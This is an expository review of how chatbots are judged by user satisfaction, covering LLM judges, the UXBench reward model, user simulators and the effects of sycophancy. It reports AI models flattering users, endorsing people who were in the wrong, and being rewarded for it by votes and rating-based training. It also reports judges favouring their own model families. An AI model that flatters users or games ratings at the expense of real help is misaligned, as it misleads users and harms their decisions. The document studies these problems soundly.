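Hong and colleagues tried several other questions to see whether the judges would do better. Adding a neutral option lowered accuracy because many models called bad replies neutral. The team also tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 with rating scales and with rubrics, which list separate qualities to score. These three models recognised 55.7% to 65.1% of bad experiences with the original yes-or-no question, 42.6% to 59.4% with scales and 20.0% to 42.4% with rubrics.

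The comparison favours the yes-or-no question because the users' feedback was either positive or negative. To compare a score out of 7 with a dislike, researchers have to decide which scores count as dissatisfaction. A poor cut-off lowers accuracy even if the scores put the replies in the right order. A good average on a rubric can also hide a serious fault. A reply with top marks for accuracy, depth and relevance but a low mark for brevity may still score well, even if the user wanted one line and dislikes it.

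Neither instructions to reason step by step nor a few worked examples helped the judges consistently. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.54 percentage points across five models when the judges first inferred who the user was, including how much the person knew about the subject, what they wanted, how they felt and what style of reply they expected. The judges had no extra information, so the conversations must have contained clues about the users that the models did not otherwise use.

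### Judges and their own model families

Some judges favoured models from their own company. In a comparison of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 preferred GPT-5.1's reply for 80.6% of requests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred its own for 83.8%. At least one of the two judges must have been badly wrong about what users would like.

Hong and colleagues report mixed evidence for their conclusion that AI judges are strongly biased towards models from their own families. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked Claude models below their rivals in every reported match, and chose its own reply over Gemini 3.1 Pro's only 24.4% of the time. As a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear favouritism towards the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won about half its matches. A judge may also prefer its own family because that family writes better replies, so measuring the bias requires people's verdicts on the same replies.

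Judges also differ in strictness. Gemini 2.5 Flash approved more than 91% of the replies from every model it judged, including 93.3% of those from DeepSeek R1. GPT-5.2 approved only 33.5% of DeepSeek R1's replies. A satisfaction rate from an automated judge is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model was the judge.

Differences in strictness are fairly easy to correct. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, propose running every new judge on the same 32 conversations, for which human ratings already exist. A formula then gives the judge's scores the same average and spread as the human ratings:

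adjusted score = human average + (human spread / judge's spread) × (score − judge's average)

For example, suppose a judge's scores average 5 with a spread of 1, and people's ratings average 8 with a spread of 0.5. A score of 6 from the judge then becomes 8.5. The formula never changes the order of the scores, so it can't correct a judge that scores the wrong reply higher.

### A judge trained on users' feedback

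Hong and colleagues then trained their own judge on 17,106 replies, about half with positive feedback and half with negative. They started from Hunyuan-3, a model from Tencent, where most of them work. The training cases came from May 2026 and the test cases from January to March.

The reward model reads one reply at a time and assigns a probability to a good verdict and to a bad one. Its score for the reply is

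score = P(good) / (P(good) + P(bad))

A reply counts as good if its score is at least 0.5. For example, if the two probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 0.6 and the reply counts as good.

The reward model was correct on 77.2% of the 2,000 test cases, only 1.9 percentage points more than Claude Opus 4.7. It recognised many more of the bad experiences but fewer of the good ones. Much of what it learned may therefore be a tendency to give negative verdicts more often, which makes sense after training on equal numbers of good and bad experiences.

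### The scores it gave other models

The researchers used this reward model to score models' replies in the other two parts of UXBench. On the 4,900 requests that had originally gone badly, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share of good replies, at 57.1%, followed by GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 56.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 44.5%, and GPT-5 mini came last with 24.0%.

Newer models tended to do better, but the correlation of 0.52 between release date and score is uncertain. It falls to 0.48 and is no longer statistically significant when the small, fast versions of models are excluded.

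The 500 complaints were harder. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a good reply only 12.8% of the time. About 46% of the replies relied mainly on an apology, while fewer than 4% went straight to the correction. One of these direct corrections gives the normal weight range for an 11-year-old girl.

These percentages should not be read as shares of users who would be satisfied. In the first part of UXBench, the reward model wrongly approved 27.6% of the bad replies. At that error rate, a model whose replies were all bad would score about 27.6% here. GPT-5 mini scored lower, and every model scored far lower on the complaints. The reward model must therefore be stricter with these requests than with those in the first part, and nobody has measured its accuracy on them against real users.

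The main check on the scores used only 30 pairs of replies. In each pair, the reward model had called one reply good and the other bad. Five experts compared the replies without knowing which models had written them, and they preferred the one rated good 83.3% of the time. With so few pairs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 93%. Replies with opposite ratings were also probably easier to tell apart than most, and the experts were not the users who had made the requests.

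The reward model might also favour models related to it. It ranked a preview version of Hunyuan 3 tenth of the 26 models. Three other judges also scored 17 of those models. Among these 17, the reward model and Gemini 2.5 Flash both ranked Hunyuan ninth, but Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked it fourteenth and GPT-5.2 ranked it sixteenth. This could be bias, or the reward model could have learned what the assistant's Chinese users like. A reward model trained on the same feedback but built on another company's model would help to show which.

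### Choosing between two replies to the same request

UXBench Pro includes a more demanding test of judges. Hong and colleagues collected 800 pairs of replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same request, and checked how often each judge chose the reply the user had preferred. Some pairs come from users who saw two replies and picked one, and others from users who asked for a new version of a reply.

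They trained several reward models, all based on Hunyuan-3, and compared them with ten human annotators:

| Judge | Training data | Chose the preferred reply |
|---|---|---|
| Scores one reply as good or bad | Likes and dislikes | 52.75% |
| Gives one reply a strength score | New versions of replies | 59.5% |
| Gives one reply a strength score | Users' choices between two replies | 61.4% |
| Reads both replies together | New versions of replies | 76.9% |
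| Reads both replies and the user's profile | New versions of replies | 81.9% |
| People | – | 82.7% |

The judge in the first row, which has a similar design to UXBench's reward model, did barely better than chance (50%), and the difference is not statistically significant with 800 pairs.

The strength scores in the next two rows work like those in the Bradley-Terry model, except that each score belongs to a reply rather than to a model. If two replies have scores r and s, the first should win with probability 1 / (1 + e^(s − r)). Training raises the score of the preferred reply and lowers the other's. This helped a little, but giving the judge both replies at once helped more, raising accuracy from 59.5% to 76.9% with the same training data. A judge that has both replies can detect when one answers a part of the question that the other skips.

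The best untrained judge, GLM-5.1, chose the preferred reply 65.3% of the time. Untrained judges did especially poorly when the replies differed in style, averaging 53.6%, against 80.7% for people. A user profile raised every judge's accuracy on these pairs. But the annotators had no profiles, so the conversations or replies must have contained clues that the judges missed. The fairest comparison is between the best judge without a profile, at 76.9%, and people, also without profiles, at 82.7%.

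The test also has a weakness, because the reward model is trained on the assumption that a new version is better than the original and could partly learn to recognise second attempts. The annotators' agreement with the recorded preferences suggests that the assumption is usually reasonable, but the researchers checked the pairs by hand before release and may have removed some doubtful ones.

### What this means for UXBench's scores

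A design that reached 77.2% in UXBench's first part reached only 52.75% in the other test, probably because the first part compares replies to different requests. A judge can do fairly well there by detecting which requests tend to end badly. For example, the messages that led to positive feedback averaged 38.9 characters, against 26.1 for those that led to negative feedback. Such clues don't help when both replies answer the same request.

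Comparing models on the same set of requests also requires a judge that can tell good replies from bad ones for any request. Suppose one model writes the better reply 60% of the time. A judge that picks the better reply 52.75% of the time would choose that model's reply in only about 50.6% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.5275 + 0.4 × 0.4725). Over 4,900 requests, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the model's measured lead would be too small to distinguish from chance.

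The gaps in UXBench are much larger than that, so the reward model was responding to something consistent in the replies. Part of it seems to be conversational style. Hong and colleagues read replies that had received opposite verdicts and found that direct openings such as "You are right" did better than formal thanks for the correction. Chinese users may well also prefer such openings. The experts' preferences also suggest that the reward model can detect large differences in quality, but two versions of a reply from the same assistant may be harder to tell apart than replies from different models.

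However, the ranking changed considerably in UXBench Pro, where the judge read both replies together. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from first of 26 models in UXBench to last of seven, behind DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, which had both been well behind it. The two benchmarks use different requests, but both sets come from dissatisfied users of a Chinese assistant. The newer ranking is safer to trust, partly because Hong and colleagues first tested its judge on real preferences. They also ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results, since swapping the replies changed the verdict 9.3% of the time.

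### HUMAINE's ceiling

Prolific's software predicts HUMAINE participants' choices with 66% accuracy, and the company tried several ways to improve on this. Having a language model read both conversations and pick the winner made almost no difference. Predictions based on numerical summaries of what the conversations were about were less accurate, at about 59%.

Another attempt, by Prolific, shows why a judge's explanations need checking. The researchers showed a language model which conversation each participant had preferred and asked it to explain why. They listed promising features from its explanations, such as whether a reply named its sources or committed to a recommendation, and had the conversations scored for these features without revealing which one was preferred. Adding the scores made predictions 1.4 percentage points worse. The explanations had sounded convincing only because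 the model already knew the answer. The same problem could affect the labels in UXBench's list of complaints.

Most of Prolific's errors were on close contests, where the choice may depend on chance or on things the software can't measure well. When one model was clearly better, its measured advantage was more than twice as large and the winner was easy to predict.

No judge can perfectly predict people who are inconsistent. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their choices 68% of the time. If they picked their usual favourite 80% of the time on every pair, they would repeat themselves this often (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), and the best possible judge would be right 80% of the time. But they may instead have been certain about some pairs and guessed on the rest. The best possible judge would then be right only 68% of the time, and Prolific's software would already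 be close to that limit.

### Agreement with observers and with users

Automated judges often agree well with people who read a transcript. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people rated how satisfying 150 conversations with task-completing assistants would be. Their ratings correlated with one another at about 0.85. Ratings from two automated judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, correlated with the human ratings at 0.85 and 0.83.

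Judges tend to agree much less with people who took part in the conversation. Züfle and colleagues tested judges on 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, who talked for at least 25 minutes and then reported how it went. The best judge's scores correlated at only 0.32 with these reports. It could tell the most successful conversations from the least successful ones 93.6% of the time, but choosing the longer conversation worked 83.2% of the time. On more typical pairs, no judge reached 70%. The judges were fairly small models and the conversations were between people, so the result may not apply to the best judges of chatbots.

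*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when real people used an AI research assistant. The team built the assistant to read a researcher's papers, infer their interests and write tailored reports. It did well in tests with simulated users and automated judges. The team then interviewed 21 people who had used it. They were satisfied with 73% of what it produced, but pointed out nine kinds of error that the tests had missed, such as overstating how much the user knew. When the team asked automated judges to predict these users' ratings, none did better than always guessing the most common answer.

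In PersTurnBench, too, judges that had no information about the user predicted ratings poorly. Wang and colleagues mostly used a small model as the judge. In a test with 20 users, they gave a larger model, GPT-5.4-mini, each user's history, and the correlation with users' ratings reached 0.42.

Observers and the software both have to judge from the transcript, so their agreement isn't surprising. High agreement is good evidence that an automated judge can replace observers, but weak evidence that it can replace users.

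### When people disagree with one another

An automated judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026), simulated users with different personalities booked hotels and restaurants through several versions of an assistant. For each of 175 pairs of conversations, two people chose the assistant that the user would have found more satisfying, or called it a tie. They agreed with each other 47.4% of the time, while two automated judges agreed with them 59.0% of the time on average.

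Ties explain part of the low agreement. People declared a tie in 22% of their ratings, while one judge did so for 0.6% of pairs and the other for 7.4%. Excluding ties, people agreed with each other 65.1% of the time and with the judges 76.3%. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues take this as support for the judges. But the users were simulated, so the study can't show whether people or judges were better at recognising a satisfied user.

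Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* to show that software can agree with people more than people agree with each other. They created two raters who followed the same rule but made random mistakes, and trained a simple model on their answers. The model's agreement with the raters had a kappa of about 0.35, compared with 0.16 between the raters. The raters' mistakes were independent, so a mistake by either one could make them disagree, while the model learned the rule and made fewer mistakes of its own.

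The calculation for a person who repeats a choice also applies here. If two people agree 65.1% of the time, and both favour the same option equally strongly in every pair, each must pick that option about 77.5% of the time. A judge that always picked the favoured option would agree with each of them about 77.5% of the time, slightly above the 76.3% in the booking study.

But such figures can also arise when users have consistently different preferences. Suppose that 80% of users always prefer a brief reply and 20% always prefer a detailed one. Two randomly chosen users agree 68% of the time, and a judge that always chooses the brief reply agrees with the average user 80% of the time. The figures would be the same if every user chose the brief reply 80% of the time and the detailed one 20% of the time. The judge would then be right about what every user usually prefers, whereas in the first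 group it is wrong about the same fifth of users every time.

*The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) points out that developers usually treat disagreement between raters as noise, which assumes there is one right answer. That assumption is reasonable for a question like which planet is largest, but often not for whether a reply was too long.

Asking the same people twice can show whether they disagree because their tastes differ or because they are unsure. People with settled tastes will repeat their answers, while people who are unsure will often change them. For this reason, *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends measuring both the agreement between raters and the consistency of each rater. It found that research on language technology very rarely reports how consistent individual raters are.

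Automated judges may be least accurate for people with unusual tastes. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) tested models designed to predict individual raters' answers instead of a single correct one. The models made larger errors for raters who disagreed more with everyone else, and this disagreement mattered more than how many answers each rater had given. A benchmark that reports only its judge's average agreement with people would not reveal this, so it could also report agreement separately for users who differ from the majority, such as those who like long replies when most people want short ones.

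## Simulated users

Benchmarks can use a recorded conversation to test how a model responds to one message, but not how a whole conversation with it would go. Suppose someone asked for a dinner recipe, got one with prawns, and replied, "I can't eat shellfish." Another model might have suggested a vegetable curry, and the recorded reply would then make no sense. In some benchmarks, all the user's messages are written in advance, so later ones can't respond to anything the model wrote. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting conversations as unnatural and shallow.

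A user simulator is a language model that plays the user. It reads each reply and writes the next message, so the conversation can go differently with each assistant. Researchers claim that simulators behave like users, for example by asking similar questions and giving up at similar points. They also claim that simulators' ratings can serve as a proxy for users' experience. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a simulator could write lifelike messages and still give every conversation the highest rating.

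### How Sim4Eval works

Hong and colleagues built a simulator called Sim4Eval for UXBench Pro. It starts with one of the benchmark's 1,000 requests and the profile of the user who made it. After the assistant replies, software searches 135,915 real follow-up messages for ones that users sent in similar situations. Each candidate gets a score:

match = 0.7 × similarity of the assistants' replies + 0.3 × similarity of the users' messages

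Similarity depends on shared words, and rare words count for more. If the assistant has just written a checklist for a visa application, the search mostly finds what real users wrote after similar checklists. The software takes the 12 best matches, removes near-duplicates, and gives three to the simulator as examples of how users phrase things and react.

The simulator then writes the next message, scores the user's state from 1 to 5 in four respects, and either continues or leaves.

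| State | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal progress | The reply is off topic | The task is complete and needs no follow-up |
| Emotional fit | The tone is clearly wrong for the user | The reply also recognises a concern the user did not state |
| Cognitive fit | The reply is unreadable because of length, jargon or disorder | The reply is immediately usable, with the right amount of detail |
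| Engagement preference | The assistant asks or does far too much or too little | The assistant anticipates exactly what the user would want next |

A conversation counts as resolved if goal progress reaches 5, and as abandoned if the simulator leaves early with goal progress of 2 or less.

### Seven assistants

The reward model ranked seven assistants twice, first by comparing single replies and then by comparing whole simulated conversations. The last two columns come from the simulator.

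| Assistant | Rank by single replies | Rank by conversations | Resolved | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1 | 1 | 37.5% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 2 | 41.4% | 1.9% |
| Hunyuan-3 | 3 | 5 | 38.7% | 2.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 4 | 34.5% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 | 37.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 7 | 34.0% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 6 | 30.7% | 1.9% |

The two rankings correlate at 0.82. Some of this agreement may come from the reward model's biases, since it produced both rankings.

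Resolution and abandonment, by contrast, have a correlation of only 0.11. Hong and colleagues conclude that they capture different aspects of a conversation. This is plausible, but seven assistants are too few to show it, because the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.70 to 0.80. Six of the assistants also had between 16 and 22 abandonments in 1,000 conversations, and chance could easily produce differences that small.

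Claude Opus 4.8 is the exception, with 47 abandonments and an ordinary resolution rate. In its abandoned conversations, final scores averaged 1.55 for goal progress and 3.53 for cognitive fit. Goal progress is low partly by definition, because a conversation with a higher score would not count as abandoned. The more informative cognitive fit score suggests that these replies were fairly easy to read but did not give the user what they wanted.

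Claude also had the most satisfied early exits, at 152, so something about its replies seems to have made the simulator leave early whether or not the conversation was going well. One possible cause is the routine offer to continue that ended 66.7% of Claude's first replies, compared with 35.2% for the next-highest assistant. Across the seven assistants, such offers had a correlation of 0.83 with early endings.

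Hong and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect the simulator's rule for stopping. The simulator may treat "Would you like me to put this in a table?" as the end of the conversation, while a person might say yes or ignore the offer and ask something else. The researchers could test this by deleting the offers from Claude's replies and rerunning the conversations. If abandonment fell to about 2%, the simulator's response to these offers would explain most of the original figure.

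### Comparing simulated and real continuations

Hong and colleagues built USimBench from 150 real conversations to check the simulator itself. The simulator receives the user's profile and the conversation up to an early, middle or late point, then takes over from the user. The researchers compare the meaning and style of its messages, and feedback such as dislikes, with those of the real user.

When given real follow-up messages as examples, 11 of the 12 language models tested as user simulators wrote messages closer in meaning to the real user's. The gains were small, at most 0.046 on a scale where 1 means the same content. The examples did not make the simulators' feedback more realistic overall. They improved the match with real users' explicit feedback for only three of the ten models with complete results, and the average match became slightly worse.

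Hunyuan-3 matched real users' style best of the 12 models, but when it rated its state on a plain scale from 1 to 5, all four scores stayed the same after the first turn in 82% of conversations. A real user's view would often change as an assistant fixed a mistake or made another. Describing each score in words and asking for evidence first seemed to help, as the scores then stayed the same in at most 5.7% of conversations. But the researchers tried this version on other models, so the new wording may not be the only reason for the drop.

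The profiles changed the simulator's behaviour. Simulated users with a "silent" profile gave explicit feedback in 7.8% of conversations, while those with an "expressive" profile did so in more than 97%. The most expressive groups reacted on nearly 90% of turns. A real user needs only five reactions in a month to count as expressive, so the simulator may exaggerate how often such users react.

### Training on real conversations

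Training a simulator on what users actually wrote might make it behave more realistically. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to simulate users, using ChatBench conversations about 237 of their exam questions. They then had the simulator discuss the other 159 with each assistant, and compared how often it and real users reached the right answer. Training raised the correlation between the two rates from 0.41 to 0.63 when the assistant was GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 when it was Llama. Before training, the simulator got far too many questions right because it didn't reproduce people's mistakes.

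Giving Llama the question directly, without a simulated user, predicted real users' accuracy with a correlation of 0.61. The trained simulator did only slightly better than this simpler method, and the untrained one did much worse. For GPT-4o, the trained simulator had a clearer advantage, at 0.63 compared with 0.49. These correlations are for accuracy, so they don't show whether a simulator would predict which conversations people found tiresome.

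Training may also fail to carry over to other tasks. UserLM is a simulator trained on real chatbot conversations from WildChat. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with 1,000 real conversations in 16 areas, from health to songwriting. UserLM was generally the most realistic, although it had trouble ending conversations at realistic points. Many of the test conversations also came from WildChat, which gave it an advantage. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested simulators on customer-service tasks. UserLM scored 62 out of 100 for resemblance to real users, below most general-purpose models, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

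### Too polite, too thorough and too easily pleased

Most simulators are ordinary assistant models told to act as users, and they still tend to behave like assistants. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) had 146 people and a set of simulated users plan trips, meals, gifts and ways to learn a skill.

| | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average message length, in tokens | 178 | 37 |
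| Conversations with a polite tone | 99.8% | 4.7% |
| Conversations with only positive feedback | 99.6% | 25.1% |
| Conversations in which the user promised to follow the advice | 95.6% | 13.6% |

Most of the people were neither polite nor rude, and 72% gave no feedback. For example, someone planning a trip might type only "cheaper hotels", while a simulated user would thank the assistant, praise its suggestions and explain the budget in full.

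Simulated users make an assistant's job easier. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play customers in τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline bookings and shop orders. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%. The simulators tended to supply every detail at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. An assistant that asks good questions therefore gains little advantage on a benchmark with users like these.

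The choice of simulator also changes the score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the same agent but changed the model that played the customer in τ-bench's shop tasks. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer could mistake a difference of this size for an improvement in the agent.

Seshadri and colleagues then tested 18 of the tasks with people. On the three hardest, the agent had failed every time with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the US. Simulated users may therefore be too difficult as well as too easy, though part of the difference is probably chance. The researchers chose these tasks because the agent had failed all five attempts, and an agent that succeeds 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

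Simulated and real conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failures of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of those with simulated users, but only 24% of those with people. In 62% of the failures with people, they blamed the person alone. A team that saw only the simulated failures might work on the agent's accuracy when many customers needed help explaining what they wanted. Some of these human errors may come from the study itself, because participants were following written instructions about someone else's order and could forget a detail that a real customer would remember.

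Simulators represent some people less accurately than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Across difficulty levels, the success rate with simulated users differed from the rate with real users by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer who relied on simulation would be less likely to notice that the agent was failing the second group.

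### Making simulators more realistic

A more detailed persona can make a simulated user less realistic. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.2 only that it was a human user, it wrote an average of 659 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users. Given a persona suited to the task, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes, it wrote 2,102. All three models they tested this way also became less realistic in how much they revealed about themselves, whereas a real person with diabetes may just ask what to eat for breakfast.

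Telling a simulator how someone writes seems to work better than telling it who they are. Dou and colleagues gave a simulator details such as how long a person's messages usually were, how they gave feedback, and whether they asked for clarification. In maths tutoring, the simulator's average message length fell from 90 words to 24, much closer to the human average of 16.

Correcting one habit can make others worse, though. Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions using what they had learned about real customers. Some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

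Automated judges are a poor check for these problems because they often reward them. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an automated judge gave simulated users a score of 0.851 and the users in reference dialogues 0.772, partly because the simulated users wrote longer and more fluent messages. *TRACER* (2026) found that a lack of typos, fillers and unfinished sentences was one of the main reasons simulated users did not seem human.

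### Whose experience the simulator reports

Hong and colleagues call Sim4Eval's scores a first-person evaluation, in contrast to the reward model's third-person judgement. The distinction has some merit, since the simulator takes part in the conversation and can ask a particular follow-up question and get a response. The simulator may also have a goal that it hasn't fully stated, which someone reading only the transcript would have to guess.

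Sim4Eval is supposed to show how the user in the profile would feel, but that user never had the conversation, so its scores are predictions, much like the reward model's. Even if language models have experiences of their own, a model's experience of a conversation would not be the user's. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues, who also used simulated users, more cautiously call their results an observer's judgement of presumed satisfaction.

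The difference matters most for burdens that only a person feels, such as the boredom and lost time of reading an 800-character reply. In UXBench Pro, every assistant got the highest of its four scores for cognitive fit, which covers length and readability, with averages between 3.71 and 3.87. But when the original reply was too wordy, the reward model judged only 32.8% of the assistants' new replies satisfactory, compared with 54.8% when the original contained a factual error. The two measures use different scales, but the pattern suggests that the simulator tolerates long replies better than users do.

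Wang and colleagues tested simulators' reports more directly by having people read and rate the same simulated conversations. In meal planning, the human readers gave variety of suggestions the lowest mark, which meant the assistant had offered only one option, in 52% of conversations. The simulated users gave that mark in 0.3%. Since they were far too generous about a fault visible in the transcript, it is hard to trust their reports of boredom or irritation, which often don't show there.

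Models also tend to give overly high ratings to conversations that real people had. When GPT-5.1 rated the customer-service conversations in the study by Zhou and colleagues, it overestimated how human the agent had seemed to customers by more than half the scale, and it also overestimated their willingness to use the agent again. But it rated task completion slightly lower than the customers did, so subtracting a fixed amount from every rating would not correct the errors.

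### When simulated users are useful

The best evidence for simulators comes from Dou and colleagues, who collected 909 conversations in which people worked on maths problems or documents with one of nine models. They had simulated users do the same tasks, and a separate judge, GPT-4o, rated the results. Giving the simulated users profiles of how people wrote and what they knew or wanted raised the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and people's from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $7 for a human one.

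The same judge's ratings had correlations of 0.83 and 0.89 with people's ratings when it read the human conversations. Replacing the people with simulators therefore lowered the correlation only a little for maths but more for documents. These figures support the claim that simulators can produce useful conversations, but not the claim about simulators' reports, because the simulated users did not give the ratings.

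There are two reasons to be careful with these correlations. They use averages for 27 groups of conversations, and an average is much easier to predict than one person's rating. The profiles also came from the human conversations. If a poor tutor had made someone impatient, the profile might describe an impatient user, and the simulated conversation would tend to go badly too.

A simulator that can separate strong models from weak ones may not clearly separate the strong ones from each other. When Dou and colleagues tested 18 assistants with their best simulators, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10 for how well they worked with the user on documents.

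Even a flawed simulator can be useful for comparing versions of an assistant. It can send each version the same 1,000 requests overnight, and if it overrates them all equally, their ranking won't change. It can also expose faults that appear only after several turns, such as repeating advice the user has already rejected. Developers can confirm these faults by reading the conversations, without relying on the simulator's scores.

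Before relying on a simulator's rankings, researchers would need to show that real users rank the same assistants similarly, including assistants not used to build the simulator. People could repeat only some of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing broadly with simulators and then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area. The simulator should also predict the human results better than simpler methods, such as testing the assistant with no user.

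Before relying on a simulator's account of an experience, researchers would need evidence from the people it is supposed to represent. They could ask users to rate a conversation as soon as it ends and have the simulator rate it from the user's side. They could then check whether the simulator's ratings match the users' ratings better than those of a judge given the same profile and transcript. They could also check whether the simulator leaves at the points where real users gave up. Sim4Eval has not yet passed such a test, so Claude's 4.7% abandonment rate is not an estimate of how many people would give up on Claude. The 47 conversations are still worth reading because some may show a real fault that Claude's developers could fix.

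## When satisfaction and benefit come apart

A benchmark could predict users' satisfaction perfectly and still give a higher score to a model that leaves them worse off. A student who gets a finished essay an hour before a deadline may well rate the model 5 out of 5, then fail the exam because they never learned the material. Developers who use ratings to rank or train models are assuming that such cases are rare.

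### From ratings to benefit

The bet depends on an argument with three premises:

- Ratings report what users experience.
- Users want better experiences.
- What users want in the moment is good for them.

If all three are true, models with higher ratings are better for their users, and training a model to earn higher ratings makes it better for them.

Ratings measure users' experience, but imprecisely. A user's overall impression can influence every answer they give, and people who click feedback buttons differ from those who don't. Researchers can reduce both problems with better questions and samples, so neither is a reason to abandon ratings.

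Most people want better experiences, but sometimes they want something else more. A learner driver may dislike an instructor who points out every mistake and still book another lesson because they want to pass the test. They might rate the lesson low for enjoyment and high for usefulness, so a benchmark's result depends on which rating it uses.

The assumption that people benefit from what they want in the moment is the weakest of the three. It is fairly safe when users can check the result, as a programmer can by running the code. It is less safe when they can't tell good help from bad. In HALIE, for example, crossword players found a model helpful even though it hardly improved their solutions. Sycophancy is an even harder case, because undeserved agreement can make a reply pleasant while making it bad advice.

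### How many votes flattery wins

Prolific had language models score HUMAINE's conversations for qualities such as sycophancy and how far the model achieved the user's goal. It then checked, across 49,383 votes, whether the model with more of each quality tended to win, and reported the results as odds ratios.

The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 75% chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio here is the number by which the odds multiply when one model's lead over the other increases by one standard deviation. In an otherwise even contest the odds start at 1, so an odds ratio of 1.33 raises them to 1.33, or a 57% chance of winning (1.33 / 2.33).

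| Quality | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, controlling for model strength | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest, with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

The control for model strength is meant to separate the effect of flattery from other reasons a model wins. Prolific attributes most of the drop from 1.33 to 1.12 to weak models that happen to flatter. But weak models lose more often, so their flattery should make the uncontrolled figure too low. The drop makes more sense if the models that won more often also flattered more. Some of them may have won partly because they flattered, in which case the control removes some of flattery's real effect and 1.12 is too low.

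With either figure, users reward effective help more than flattery, and they don't reward length. Prolific also found that more effective answers that were neither longer nor more flattering won 2.49 times as many votes as less effective answers that were longer or more flattering.

That ratio may be shrinking. According to Prolific, the share of contests decided by surface appeal rose from 6.6% towards 9% between mid-2025 and 2026, while the margin by which more deserving wins outnumbered them fell from about 10 percentage points to 6. If these figures count the same two kinds of win, the ratio fell from about 2.5 to about 1.7. Prolific attributes the change to models becoming more alike in quality, which leaves more contests to be decided by flattery.

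People also rewarded praise about equally in good and bad answers. They slightly preferred overconfident answers to appropriately doubtful ones, which could matter a lot in a conversation about chest pain.

### Why a small reward matters in training

Sycophancy has little effect on HUMAINE's ranking. When Prolific re-ranked the models after removing the estimated effects of sycophancy, response length and unfounded confidence, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the old one.

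Training is different because it changes the model to score higher on whatever the reward model rewards. Suppose a developer trains a model on votes like these, and it becomes three standard deviations more flattering but no more useful. If each standard deviation multiplies its odds of winning by 1.12, the new version's odds against the old one are 1.12³, or about 1.4, so it wins 58% of their contests. With the uncontrolled figure of 1.33, it wins 70%. The developer could easily mistake this for progress. If every company did the same, the ranking would stay the same, and nobody would notice from the leaderboard that the models had become more flattering.

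Models can also learn to flatter more easily than they can learn to give better answers. "What a thoughtful question" suits almost any request, while better advice on a tenancy dispute requires more knowledge of tenancy law.

The calculation assumes that users never tire of flattery, but they probably do. Developers can also train models to flatter less, and some apparently do. Prolific found essentially no correlation between how recently a model had joined HUMAINE and how sycophantic it was.

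### Flattery in personal advice

Votes can show that people like flattery, but not how it affects them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) studied its effects on people in personal conflicts.

They first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they are in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models endorsed their actions 51% of the time on average. On more general requests for advice, the models endorsed people's actions 48% more often than human advisers did.

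In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts like these and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic or a critical model for eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts.

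People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and said they were more likely to return to it. A benchmark based on any of these measures would have favoured the model that made people less willing to apologise.
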